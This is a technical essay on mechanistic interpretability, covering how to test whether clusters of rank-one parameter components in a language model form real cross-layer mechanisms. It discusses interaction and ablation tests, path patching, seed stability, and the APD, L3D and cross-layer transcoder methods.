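One piece seems to depend on the other when effects are measured in probabilities, but each seems to be partly a backup for the other when they are measured in log-probabilities. Log-odds are the better choice for a single token because a language model computes probabilities by applying a softmax to the tokens' scores. If each piece adds a fixed amount to the bracket's score and leaves the other tokens' scores alone, the effects add up exactly in log-odds, but not in probabilities or log-probabilities. Any interaction that remains in log-odds then comes from the network before the final softmax.

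Even this test is imperfect. In the smaller graph for the same prompt, the third-layer piece connects strongly to pieces that feed the fourth-layer one, which should make the interaction negative. A backup effect elsewhere may cancel this, or the attribution may overstate the connection's importance. Cutting the connection would help determine which explanation is right.

### A cluster that passes one test and fails the other

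The numbers in this example are invented. An algorithm proposes a cluster with two pieces in the second layer and two in the fourth, labelled "computer code". The test uses 1,000 positions in code, half where the next token is a closing bracket and half where it is the indentation of a new line. The table shows how much each removal lowers the log-odds of the correct token.

| Removed | Closing brackets | Indentation | Average |
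|---|---|---|---|
| Second-layer pieces | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Fourth-layer pieces | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| All four pieces | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Most damaging of 199 matched random groups | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The cluster easily passes the removal test, since removing it does far more damage than removing any of the random groups (p = 0.005). The effect is specific to code if other text is unaffected. But the interaction is $1.4-0.8-0.6=0$, because the cluster contains one mechanism for brackets and another for indentation, as the columns for the two kinds of token show. The two were grouped together because both matter in code.

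Now suppose the second-layer pieces had supplied information that the fourth-layer pieces used. The average falls might then have been 1.3 after removing the second-layer pieces, 1.2 after removing the fourth-layer pieces and 1.4 after removing all four, an interaction of −1.1. Removing all four pieces has the same average effect in both clusters, so the removal test can't distinguish between them.

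To check for a chain more directly, we can cut the influence of the early members on the late ones and leave everything else in place. This takes three runs:

1. Run the intact network and record the activation $a_c$ of each late member.
2. Run it again without the early members and record the new activations $a'_c$.
3. Restore the early members, but give each late member the activation from the second run.

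The last step is easy with rank-one pieces, because each writes a single number along a fixed direction. We only have to add

$$\sum_{c\in L}(a'_c-a_c)\,U_c$$

to the outputs of the matrices that contain the late members. If these lie in more than one layer, $a_c$ should be the value the member would otherwise have had in the third run, since an earlier replacement may have changed it. In the invented code cluster, the cut would change nothing. In the chain, it would lower the log-odds by 1.1 if the effects were linear, and the remaining 0.2 of the early members' effect would reach the output by other routes.

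Researchers who study attention heads call this path patching. It also blocks indirect influence, such as an early member's effect on a late one through a piece outside the cluster. If the whole effect depends on such a piece, the cluster is probably missing a member.

Failing either test is not enough reason to reject a cluster whose members work in parallel. Two rank-one pieces that together pass two numbers through a matrix may form one mechanism, even though removing them can have purely additive effects. It then matters whether later pieces use the two numbers as a unit. Changing the ratio of the two numbers and checking whether later pieces respond to the mixture would tell us more about this than removing either piece.

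The 67-million-parameter model rescales its activations before each block, so removing any two large pieces can produce some interaction, even if they aren't part of the same mechanism. We should therefore compute $I$ for the matched random groups as well. For a cluster with many members, dividing it by layer takes only three ablated runs over the prompts. Testing every pair is more informative but takes 56 ablated runs for a cluster of ten (10 single removals, 45 pairs and the full cluster).

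### Other text and predicted edits

A cluster is meant to describe a mechanism on every input where it matters, so its results should hold on other kinds of text. The best texts for testing this separate the proposed mechanism from its likely confounders, as minified code does by keeping brackets but removing indentation. Close variants of the original prompt aren't enough. For instance, the model also predicts a closing angle bracket straight after the letter u, with a probability of 0.119, and the graph for that prediction looks much like the original one. This similarity is only weak evidence of how the same components behave in a web page or a chat log.

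It is easy to explain the result of an ablation after seeing it, so the most demanding test is to write down a prediction beforehand. Bushnaq and colleagues came close to this when they edited one subcomponent by hand. Six pieces of the third layer's MLP output matrix respond to the first character of an emoticon and barely respond elsewhere, even to the same character in other uses. They chose one of the six and changed what it writes, so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face, with the letter o for a mouth. If $u_o$ is the direction that promotes the letter o, the new matrix is

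$$W'=W-\Big(U_c+\alpha\frac{u_o}{\|u_o\|}\Big)V_c^\top$$

This replaces the old write vector with a new one of strength $\alpha$. This piece's alignment with $V_c$ is negative on emoticons, so with the minus sign the two negatives cancel and the letter o becomes more likely.

The edit worked as intended. To compare it with ordinary training, Bushnaq and colleagues also trained LoRA adapters, which are low-rank additions, for the same matrix. Adapters trained on ten examples disturbed the 20 tokens on each side of an emoticon less than the hand edit did, but they disturbed the rest of the text more. Adapters trained on 947 examples did better on both. Bushnaq and colleagues say they cherry-picked the task because the model had a few pieces devoted to emoticons.

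The edit is encouraging but limited evidence for the decomposition. It shows that the vector $V_c$ picks out emoticons well enough to be a useful switch. It is much weaker evidence about what the piece originally did, because the edit discards the original write vector. The edit also left the other five emoticon pieces in place, so the experiment doesn't show whether the six work together. Bushnaq and colleagues knew which way the edit should push the model's prediction, but they don't report a numerical forecast made in advance.

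To test a cluster, we could change an early member and predict the effect on a late one. If a cluster carries the type of an open bracket, we could run the model on a text with an open angle bracket, but replace the early members' activations with those from a text with an open round bracket. The late members should then respond as they do to a round bracket, and the model should predict a closing round bracket. If the replacement activations come from another text with an open angle bracket, the model's prediction should stay about the same.

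The idea of testing a cluster by swapping its activations comes from causal scrubbing, a method that Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research developed for testing interpretability hypotheses. A researcher states which differences between inputs matter to each part of a network, then replaces each part's activations with those from other inputs that should make no difference if the hypothesis is right. If performance falls, the hypothesis has left something out. Removing a cluster only shows that the network needs it, whereas swapping its activations also tests the description of what it carries.

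The forecasts need a baseline, such as the sum of the effects of editing each cluster member alone. One could use the cluster's description to predict the log-odds after an edit on, say, 50 new prompts, and compare these predictions with the baseline's. If the description doesn't predict the log-odds better than the sum does, there is little reason to group the members.

### Finding the cluster again with another seed

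Training a decomposition starts from random values, so one can repeat it with a different seed and check which results recur. Bushnaq and colleagues trained VPD on the same model with five seeds. For each object in one run, they found the highest cosine similarity to any object in another run, then averaged these values. They did the same for transcoders.

| Objects compared | Average similarity to the best match |
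|---|---|
| VPD write vectors ($U$) | 0.48 |
| VPD read vectors ($V$) | 0.52 |
| VPD rank-one pieces | 0.28 |
| VPD clustered components | 0.32 |
| VPD rank-one pieces at initialisation | 0.01 |
| Per-layer transcoders, ordinary training | 0.81 |
| Per-layer transcoders, trained on the model's final output | 0.44 |

The components are far more similar than expected by chance, but even their best matches are fairly poor. If two components have a similarity of 0.32, projecting one onto the other captures only about 10% of its squared length.

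It would be wrong to compare 0.28 directly with 0.81, though, because similarities between matrices are usually lower than similarities between vectors. For two rank-one matrices,

$$\cos(UV^\top,\,U'V'^\top)=\cos(U,U')\cdot\cos(V,V')$$

The similarity of two pieces is the product of their read-vector and write-vector similarities, so two pieces that match at 0.8 on both have a similarity of only 0.64. Multiplying VPD's two vector scores gives about 0.25, so a score of 0.28 for the whole pieces is expected. Chance similarity is also lower for whole pieces than for vectors, at about 0.01 versus about 0.13 at initialisation.

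Comparing vectors is fairer, and ordinary transcoders still score higher, at 0.81 against about 0.5 for VPD. Most of their advantage seems to come from the training objective. VPD only has to reproduce the model's final output, whereas ordinary transcoders learn to reproduce each MLP's activations, including noise, which leaves them less freedom. Transcoders trained on the final output score 0.44, slightly below VPD.

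Clustering raises the agreement score between seeds only from 0.28 to 0.32, and this small improvement is harder to interpret. Suppose the true mechanism is a two-by-two identity matrix. One run might split it along the two axes, and another along the two diagonals. Each piece has a similarity of 0.5 with either piece from the other run, but both pairs add up to the same matrix. If differences of this kind explained most of the disagreement between seeds, correct clusters would be much more alike than the pieces.

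This may be because most clusters contain a single piece, in which case grouping changes very little. The random merging may also produce different clusters from similar pieces, or the runs may really disagree about the parts. Bushnaq and colleagues don't report the cluster sizes or the score for random groups of pieces, so we can't tell from the comparison which explanations are right. Running the clustering algorithm several times on one decomposition would at least show how much of the disagreement comes from the merging.

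### More than one correct answer?

Bushnaq and colleagues aren't sure how much weight to give these similarities. They suggest that a network may have many equally good, mechanistically faithful sets of mechanisms rather than a single correct one. If so, two runs could differ without either being wrong. They would like decompositions to agree across seeds, other things being equal, but consider mechanistic faithfulness more important.

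Evidence from very small networks makes this plausible. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions, which allowed them to search the candidate explanations exhaustively. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same network's behaviour, and that one circuit could have several interpretations. They raise the possibility that an explanation needn't be unique if it supports correct predictions and interventions. In later work on larger models, *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), Méloux, Portet and Peyrard found that the circuits returned by a popular discovery method varied considerably with the data and settings.

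These results don't transfer directly to parameter decomposition, because parameter-faithfulness and mechanistic faithfulness rule out some explanations that merely reproduce the right output. But the two requirements don't guarantee a unique answer, as the identity matrix shows. VPD's pieces also meet the mechanistic faithfulness requirement only under fairly weak attacks.

Accepting many correct answers too readily could also excuse any failure to replicate. Two descriptions of the same network can be equally good only if they predict the same behavior. The two ways of splitting the identity matrix meet this condition, since they predict the same result for any change to the whole matrix. Suppose instead that one run puts a bracket piece and an indentation piece in the same cluster, implying that they interact, while another run separates them, implying that they don't. At least one of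 these clusterings is wrong, and the interaction test can show which.

We can therefore compare clusters from different seeds by their effects as well as their weights. We remove a cluster from the model, record how much each token's log-odds change on a fixed set of texts, and repeat this for its counterpart from the other run. The two sets of changes might correlate strongly even if the weights have a similarity of 0.3. One reason is that much of a piece's read vector may lie along directions in which the activations hardly vary, so two pieces with different weights can do nearly the same thing. When comparing attention heads, Bushnaq and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by weighting each direction by how much the activations vary along it.

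This comparison also needs the matched random groups, because removing almost anything important may hurt the same difficult tokens. If a cluster resembles its counterpart from another seed no more than it resembles those groups, the clustering has probably not found a stable mechanism. If the effects of the cluster and its counterpart agree closely, the next step is to check whether they also span the same layers and show the same interaction between early and late members, because two clusters can have the same total effect on the output but act through different routes in the network.

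## Learning whole components instead of clustering afterwards

If a piece learned the wrong shape because its partners were not yet part of the same component, clustering can't repair it. The alternative is to learn the pieces and their grouping at the same time, as APD did. Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation that developed APD, planned to find rank-one pieces first and group them afterwards, largely to save computation. This raises the question of which of APD's problems made separate clustering necessary.

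### How APD trains whole components

Each APD component $P_c$ is a vector as long as the network's full list of weights. Training repeats four steps on each batch of inputs:

1. Add up all the components and penalise the squared difference between the sum and the original weights.
2. Estimate how much each component affects the output on each input. This estimate is the component's attribution.
3. Keep the components with the highest attributions, run the network on their sum alone, and penalise any difference from the original output.
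4. Penalise the kept components for their rank.

The attribution comes from the gradient of each output $f_o$ with respect to the weights:

$$A_c(x)=\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_{o=1}^{d}\big(\nabla_\theta f_o(x)\cdot P_c\big)^2}$$

where $d$ is the number of outputs. The product inside the brackets estimates how much output $o$ would change if we removed the component.

Step 3 fixes the number of kept components for the whole batch, at an average of $k$ per input, so an input that needs three components can have three while another has none. For its multilayer networks, APD also penalises differences from the original network in some of the hidden activations, because the kept components could otherwise produce the right output by a different computation.

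The rank penalty uses singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix acts along each of its independent directions. A matrix's rank is the number of singular values that are not zero. With $\lambda_{c,l,m}$ for the singular values of component $c$ in matrix $l$, the penalty is

$$\sum_{c\ \text{kept}}\ \sum_{l,m}|\lambda_{c,l,m}|^p$$

At $p=0.9$, APD's penalty is 1 for one singular value of 1 and about 1.07 for two of 0.5, so it slightly encourages concentrating a component in fewer directions.

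Braun and colleagues derived these penalties from an ideal objective with the same two terms as VPD's clustering score, one for specifying which components are in use and one for their total rank. APD therefore evaluates the same merges as the clustering algorithm, but while the pieces being merged can still change.

### What APD recovered across two layers

The cross-layer test used the two-layer version of the network that computes $x_i+\text{ReLU}(x_i)$ for 100 inputs. Braun and colleagues gave APD 200 components and expected half of them to go unused. To see which neurons a component used for a function, they multiplied how strongly each neuron read the function's input by how strongly it wrote to the matching output. In both layers, most components used the same neurons that the original network used for one function. Switching off half of the components gave much the same result as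 in the one-layer network.

However, more components handled two functions than in the one-layer network, and this was hard to fix by changing $k$. With $k$ at 1.28, as in the one-layer trial, a batch of 2,048 inputs had places for 2,621 components but, by the researchers' count, needed only about 2,048. APD filled the spare places by splitting some functions across several components. Setting $k$ to 1 reduced the splitting, but roughly half of all batches then had more active functions than places, and more components learned two complete functions.

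Limiting each component to rank one in every matrix almost completely solved both problems. Such a component could still span both layers, but it could not also perform a second function. This is probably the most encouraging result for joint learning. However, the limit also rules out the shared rank-50 output component that SPD later found in this network. If SPD's answer is right, the rank limit gave tidy results by excluding the correct decomposition.

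### Why APD did not scale

Full-size components take a lot of memory, and the attributions take a lot of computation because the formula requires one backward pass through the network for each output. The toy network has 100 outputs, but the 67-million-parameter language model has 50,277 at every token position. Braun and colleagues think random sampling might reduce the number of passes to one.

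Gradient-based attribution is also inaccurate for large changes, as with saturated attention, and it can overstate the effect of removing a component that spans several layers. For example, a network that computes $y=w_2w_1x$ with $w_1=2$ and $w_2=3$ outputs 6 on the input 1. Removing a component that contains both weights reduces the output to 0, a change of 6. But the gradient is 3 for $w_1$ and 2 for $w_2$, so the component's attribution is $3\times2+2\times3=12$. A component that contains only $w_1$ gets an attribution of 6, although removing it also reduces the output to 0. Selecting the top $k$ components by attribution can therefore favour those that span more layers.

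It isn't clear that poor attributions caused APD's trouble on toy networks. In the discussion under Apollo Research's announcement, one of the developers wrote that early versions measured attributions by removing components one at a time, and that this made little difference to the results. Most of those tests, though, used the hand-built network. Braun and colleagues report that the outcome depended mainly on the relative weights of the loss terms and, to a lesser extent, on $k$. The learning-rate schedule, batch size and length of training mattered less.

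The rank penalty has the opposite effect to the attributions and discourages components that span layers. Suppose four equally strong neurons compute one function of one input. If they are all in one MLP, the function needs a rank-one piece of the input matrix and another of the output matrix, for a total rank of 2. If two of the neurons are in a later MLP, the total rank is 4. The penalty that APD uses in practice rises by about 46% at $p=0.9$, because each piece now covers half as many neurons and its singular value is $1/\sqrt2$ times the original. VPD's clustering score counts rank the same way, so its rank penalty would double.

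Braun and colleagues suspect that this bias may have affected the hand-built network, where some output weights ended up in the wrong component. They also left components that act on several dimensions at once for future work, and APD later failed on the toy network with a hidden identity matrix. This gap is serious because such components are among the main reasons to group pieces.

### Directions that rebuild the gradients

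In local loss landscape decomposition, Chrisman and colleagues look for whole-network directions without requiring them to add up to the weights. They pair each input $x_i$ with the output $y_r$ that the network gives on another, randomly chosen input. They then compute the gradient

$$\nabla_W D\big(f(x_i,W),\,y_r\big)$$

where $D$ measures the difference between the two outputs. This gradient shows which small weight changes would move the output on $x_i$ towards or away from the other output. A weight that plays no part in processing $x_i$ has a gradient of zero.

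The method, L3D for short, learns two matrices. $V^{\text{in}}$ turns each gradient into a short list of numbers, one for each direction that the method is to learn. L3D keeps only the largest numbers in the batch, and $V^{\text{out}}$ converts them back into a full gradient:

$$\nabla_W D\approx V^{\text{out}}\Lambda V^{\text{in}}\,\nabla_W D$$

Here $\Lambda$ sets the discarded numbers to zero. Training minimises the difference between the two sides, relative to the size of the original gradient. Each column of $V^{\text{out}}$ is a direction in the space of all weights, and Chrisman and colleagues call this direction a subnetwork. A subnetwork can include weights from every matrix in the network from the start, and limiting its rank in each matrix saves memory.

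One test used a network with ten inputs, five hidden units and ten outputs. Each output was a different weighted sum of the inputs, with weights drawn at random between 0 and 3. Every input had to pass through the same five hidden units, so the ten mechanisms shared weights. L3D found ten subnetworks, each mainly handling one input, and reconstructed the gradients with an error of 6.4%. Chrisman and colleagues then traced the strongest path through each subnetwork to estimate the original weighted sums, up to an overall scale. The estimates matched the true values with an $r^2$ of 0.92.

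In a deeper network with four hidden layers that squared each of five inputs, L3D again found one subnetwork per input, each running through all the layers. Moving the weights along one subnetwork's direction mostly changed the matching output, even when the move was fairly large. The reconstruction error was 32%, which Chrisman and colleagues attribute largely to a setting that allowed less than one subnetwork per input on average.

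The results are less clear for mechanisms of higher rank. In another network, 30 inputs came in groups of five that were always active together, so each group should have needed a component of rank five. L3D found the groups and left its spare subnetworks unused. But subnetworks of rank one reconstructed the gradients almost as well as those of rank five, so the true rank was hard to determine from the reconstruction error. One reason may be that the inputs were all positive. For five numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a single direction that weights them equally captures about 80% of their squared length.

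L3D has a more basic limitation for anyone who wants parameter components. Its directions have unit length and arbitrary sign, and nothing makes them add up to the network's weights. We learn a mechanism's direction but not how much of it the network contains, so it is unclear how far to move the weights to remove it. The usual checks of parameter-faithfulness and harmless ablation therefore don't apply directly. Chrisman and colleagues could switch off a computation completely in a simple toy network, but say this is less straightforward in more complex ones.

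They also tried L3D on a language model with 8 million parameters, trained on children's stories. To save memory and computation, they decomposed only one attention block, into 100 subnetworks, with an error of 40%. Each subnetwork combined parts of the query, key, value and output matrices, and many seemed interpretable. For one subnetwork, the strongest examples all ended in the word "Thank", where the next word was "you". This is some evidence that L3D can join pieces across the matrices of one block in a real model, but it doesn't test mechanisms that span layers.

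### Cross-layer transcoders

A cross-layer transcoder also learns units that span layers, since each feature can write to several. A single unit can represent a feature that several layers repeat, without clustering. But each feature reads from only one layer, so it can't represent a mechanism in which a later layer combines an earlier result with new information.

A transcoder can skip steps in the network's computation. Suppose the first layer detects an opening bracket and the third layer uses this to work out which closing bracket will be needed. If the first layer's activations contain enough information to predict the third layer's output, one transcoder feature can write that output directly. That feature would be an accurate cross-layer unit, but it would leave out how the network computed the output. Parameter components can't skip steps as easily because they have to run inside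 the original architecture.

Bushnaq and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on their 67-million-parameter model and used them to replace all four MLPs at once. VPD's subcomponents raised the loss less than the transcoders did, both for a given number of active units and for a given number of active parameters. The second comparison is fairer because a transcoder feature has a separate write vector for each layer it writes to. In this model, a first-layer feature has one read vector and four write vectors of 768 numbers each, for a total of 3,840, the same as one VPD subcomponent of an MLP matrix.

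The comparison still favoured VPD, because only VPD had trained on the model's final output. When Bushnaq and colleagues gave both methods the same objective, VPD's lead disappeared, although VPD's results depended less on whether it was tested with its training objective. The comparison also used only single subcomponents, so it can't show whether VPD's clusters are better cross-layer units than transcoder features.

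### A square and its diagonal

Testing pieces separately is much stricter than testing the finished component. Suppose two pieces will later join the same cluster, and the network needs neither on a certain input. During training, each piece has its own mask between 0 and 1, so the output must stay the same for every pair of mask values, which together form a square. Once the pieces form one component, they share a mask, so the output only has to stay the same along the square's diagonal, where the two values are equal.

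The two tests disagree when the pieces cancel. Suppose one adds 5 to an output and the other subtracts 5. The table shows the resulting error for different masks, with the diagonal in bold:

| | Second piece absent | Second piece at half | Second piece whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| First piece whole | +5 | +2.5 | **0** |
| First piece at half | +2.5 | **0** | −2.5 |
| First piece absent | **0** | −2.5 | −5 |

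Removing both pieces is harmless, but removing either alone is not. The squared error averages 25/6, or about 4.2, when each piece has its own random mask, and is always zero when they share one.

Training can lower this error in two ways, and both affect the clusters. It can mark the two pieces as important, which makes the finished cluster look active on an input that doesn't need it. Or it can change the pieces until each is harmless alone, even if the original pair would have made a simpler component. The difference between testing with separate masks and testing with a shared mask grows with the size of the cluster. Ten pieces have 1,024 combinations of fully on and fully off with separate masks, but only two with a shared mask.

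A shared mask helps less if the pieces act one after the other. Suppose a first-layer piece writes 5, and a third-layer piece reads that number and subtracts it again. With masks $m_1$ and $m_3$, the error is

$$5m_1-5m_1m_3=5m_1(1-m_3)$$

If both masks equal $m$, the error becomes $5m(1-m)$, which is zero when $m$ is 0 or 1 and peaks at 1.25 when $m = 0.5$. Sharing the mask lowers the worst error from 5 to 1.25, but even the finished component fails a test with partial ablation. A method for cross-layer components may need to allow for this, perhaps by giving full removal more weight than partial removal.

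If the extra strictness causes substantial problems, Bushnaq and colleagues suggest moving the clustering into training, so that the clusters can influence which masks the test uses. They leave this to future work.

### Putting the grouping back into training

The simplest version would cluster the subcomponents partway through training and then draw one random number for each cluster instead of one for each piece. This would be risky if the pieces kept separate importances. Recall the small matrix that doubles one number and triples another, and the cheating split into $A$, $B$, $T$ and $-T$. On the input (1, 1), only $T$ counts as important, and it gives the right output of (2, 3). If the other three pieces share a random number $r$, they add

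$$r\,\big[(2,0)+(0,3)-(2,3)\big]=(0,0)$$

so the output is right for every $r$. The same is true of the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1). The cheat that separate masks exposed would pass.

Giving the cluster a single importance as well as a single mask prevents this. One of the four pieces is important on every input, so the cluster would always stay whole and the cheat would have no benefit. Early clusters may be wrong, because the importances that define them are unreliable at first. Recomputing the clusters regularly would be safer than setting them once.

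Another option is to learn components that each have a rank-one piece in every matrix and a single importance, much like the version of APD that worked best on the two-layer network. SPD's trained importances already replace both the gradient attributions and the fixed $k$, and they don't require a component to stay within one matrix. Memory would be manageable too. In the 67-million-parameter model, each component would take 55,296 numbers, so 10,000 of them would take about 553 million. VPD's subcomponents need about 4.5 times fewer, but 10,000 full-size components would need 280 billion.

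These components would still need grouping if a mechanism had a higher rank in any one matrix, as an identity matrix does. Attention is also difficult because the query and key parts of a mechanism often matter at different token positions. If each component had a single importance at each position, the whole component would count as important at both positions, even though each position needed only one part. This would lengthen the description, and the minimality loss might then split the component in two.

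To address the bias against components that span layers, Braun and colleagues would also like a measure of simplicity that doesn't depend on how a network divides its computation into layers. They tentatively suggest a variant of the local learning coefficient, which measures how freely the weights can change without raising the loss.

A cruder fix would penalize each component only for its highest rank in any one matrix, instead of the sum of its ranks. The four-neuron function would then get the same penalty whether it used one MLP or two. But joining unrelated pieces from different matrices would no longer add to the penalty either. Two rank-one pieces from different layers that were never active together would form a component of rank one, and the list of components would get shorter. A cluster could collect one unrelated piece from each of the 24 matrices in this way. The penalty that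 discourages real cross-layer mechanisms also keeps out these false ones, so lowering it would require other evidence that the pieces work together.
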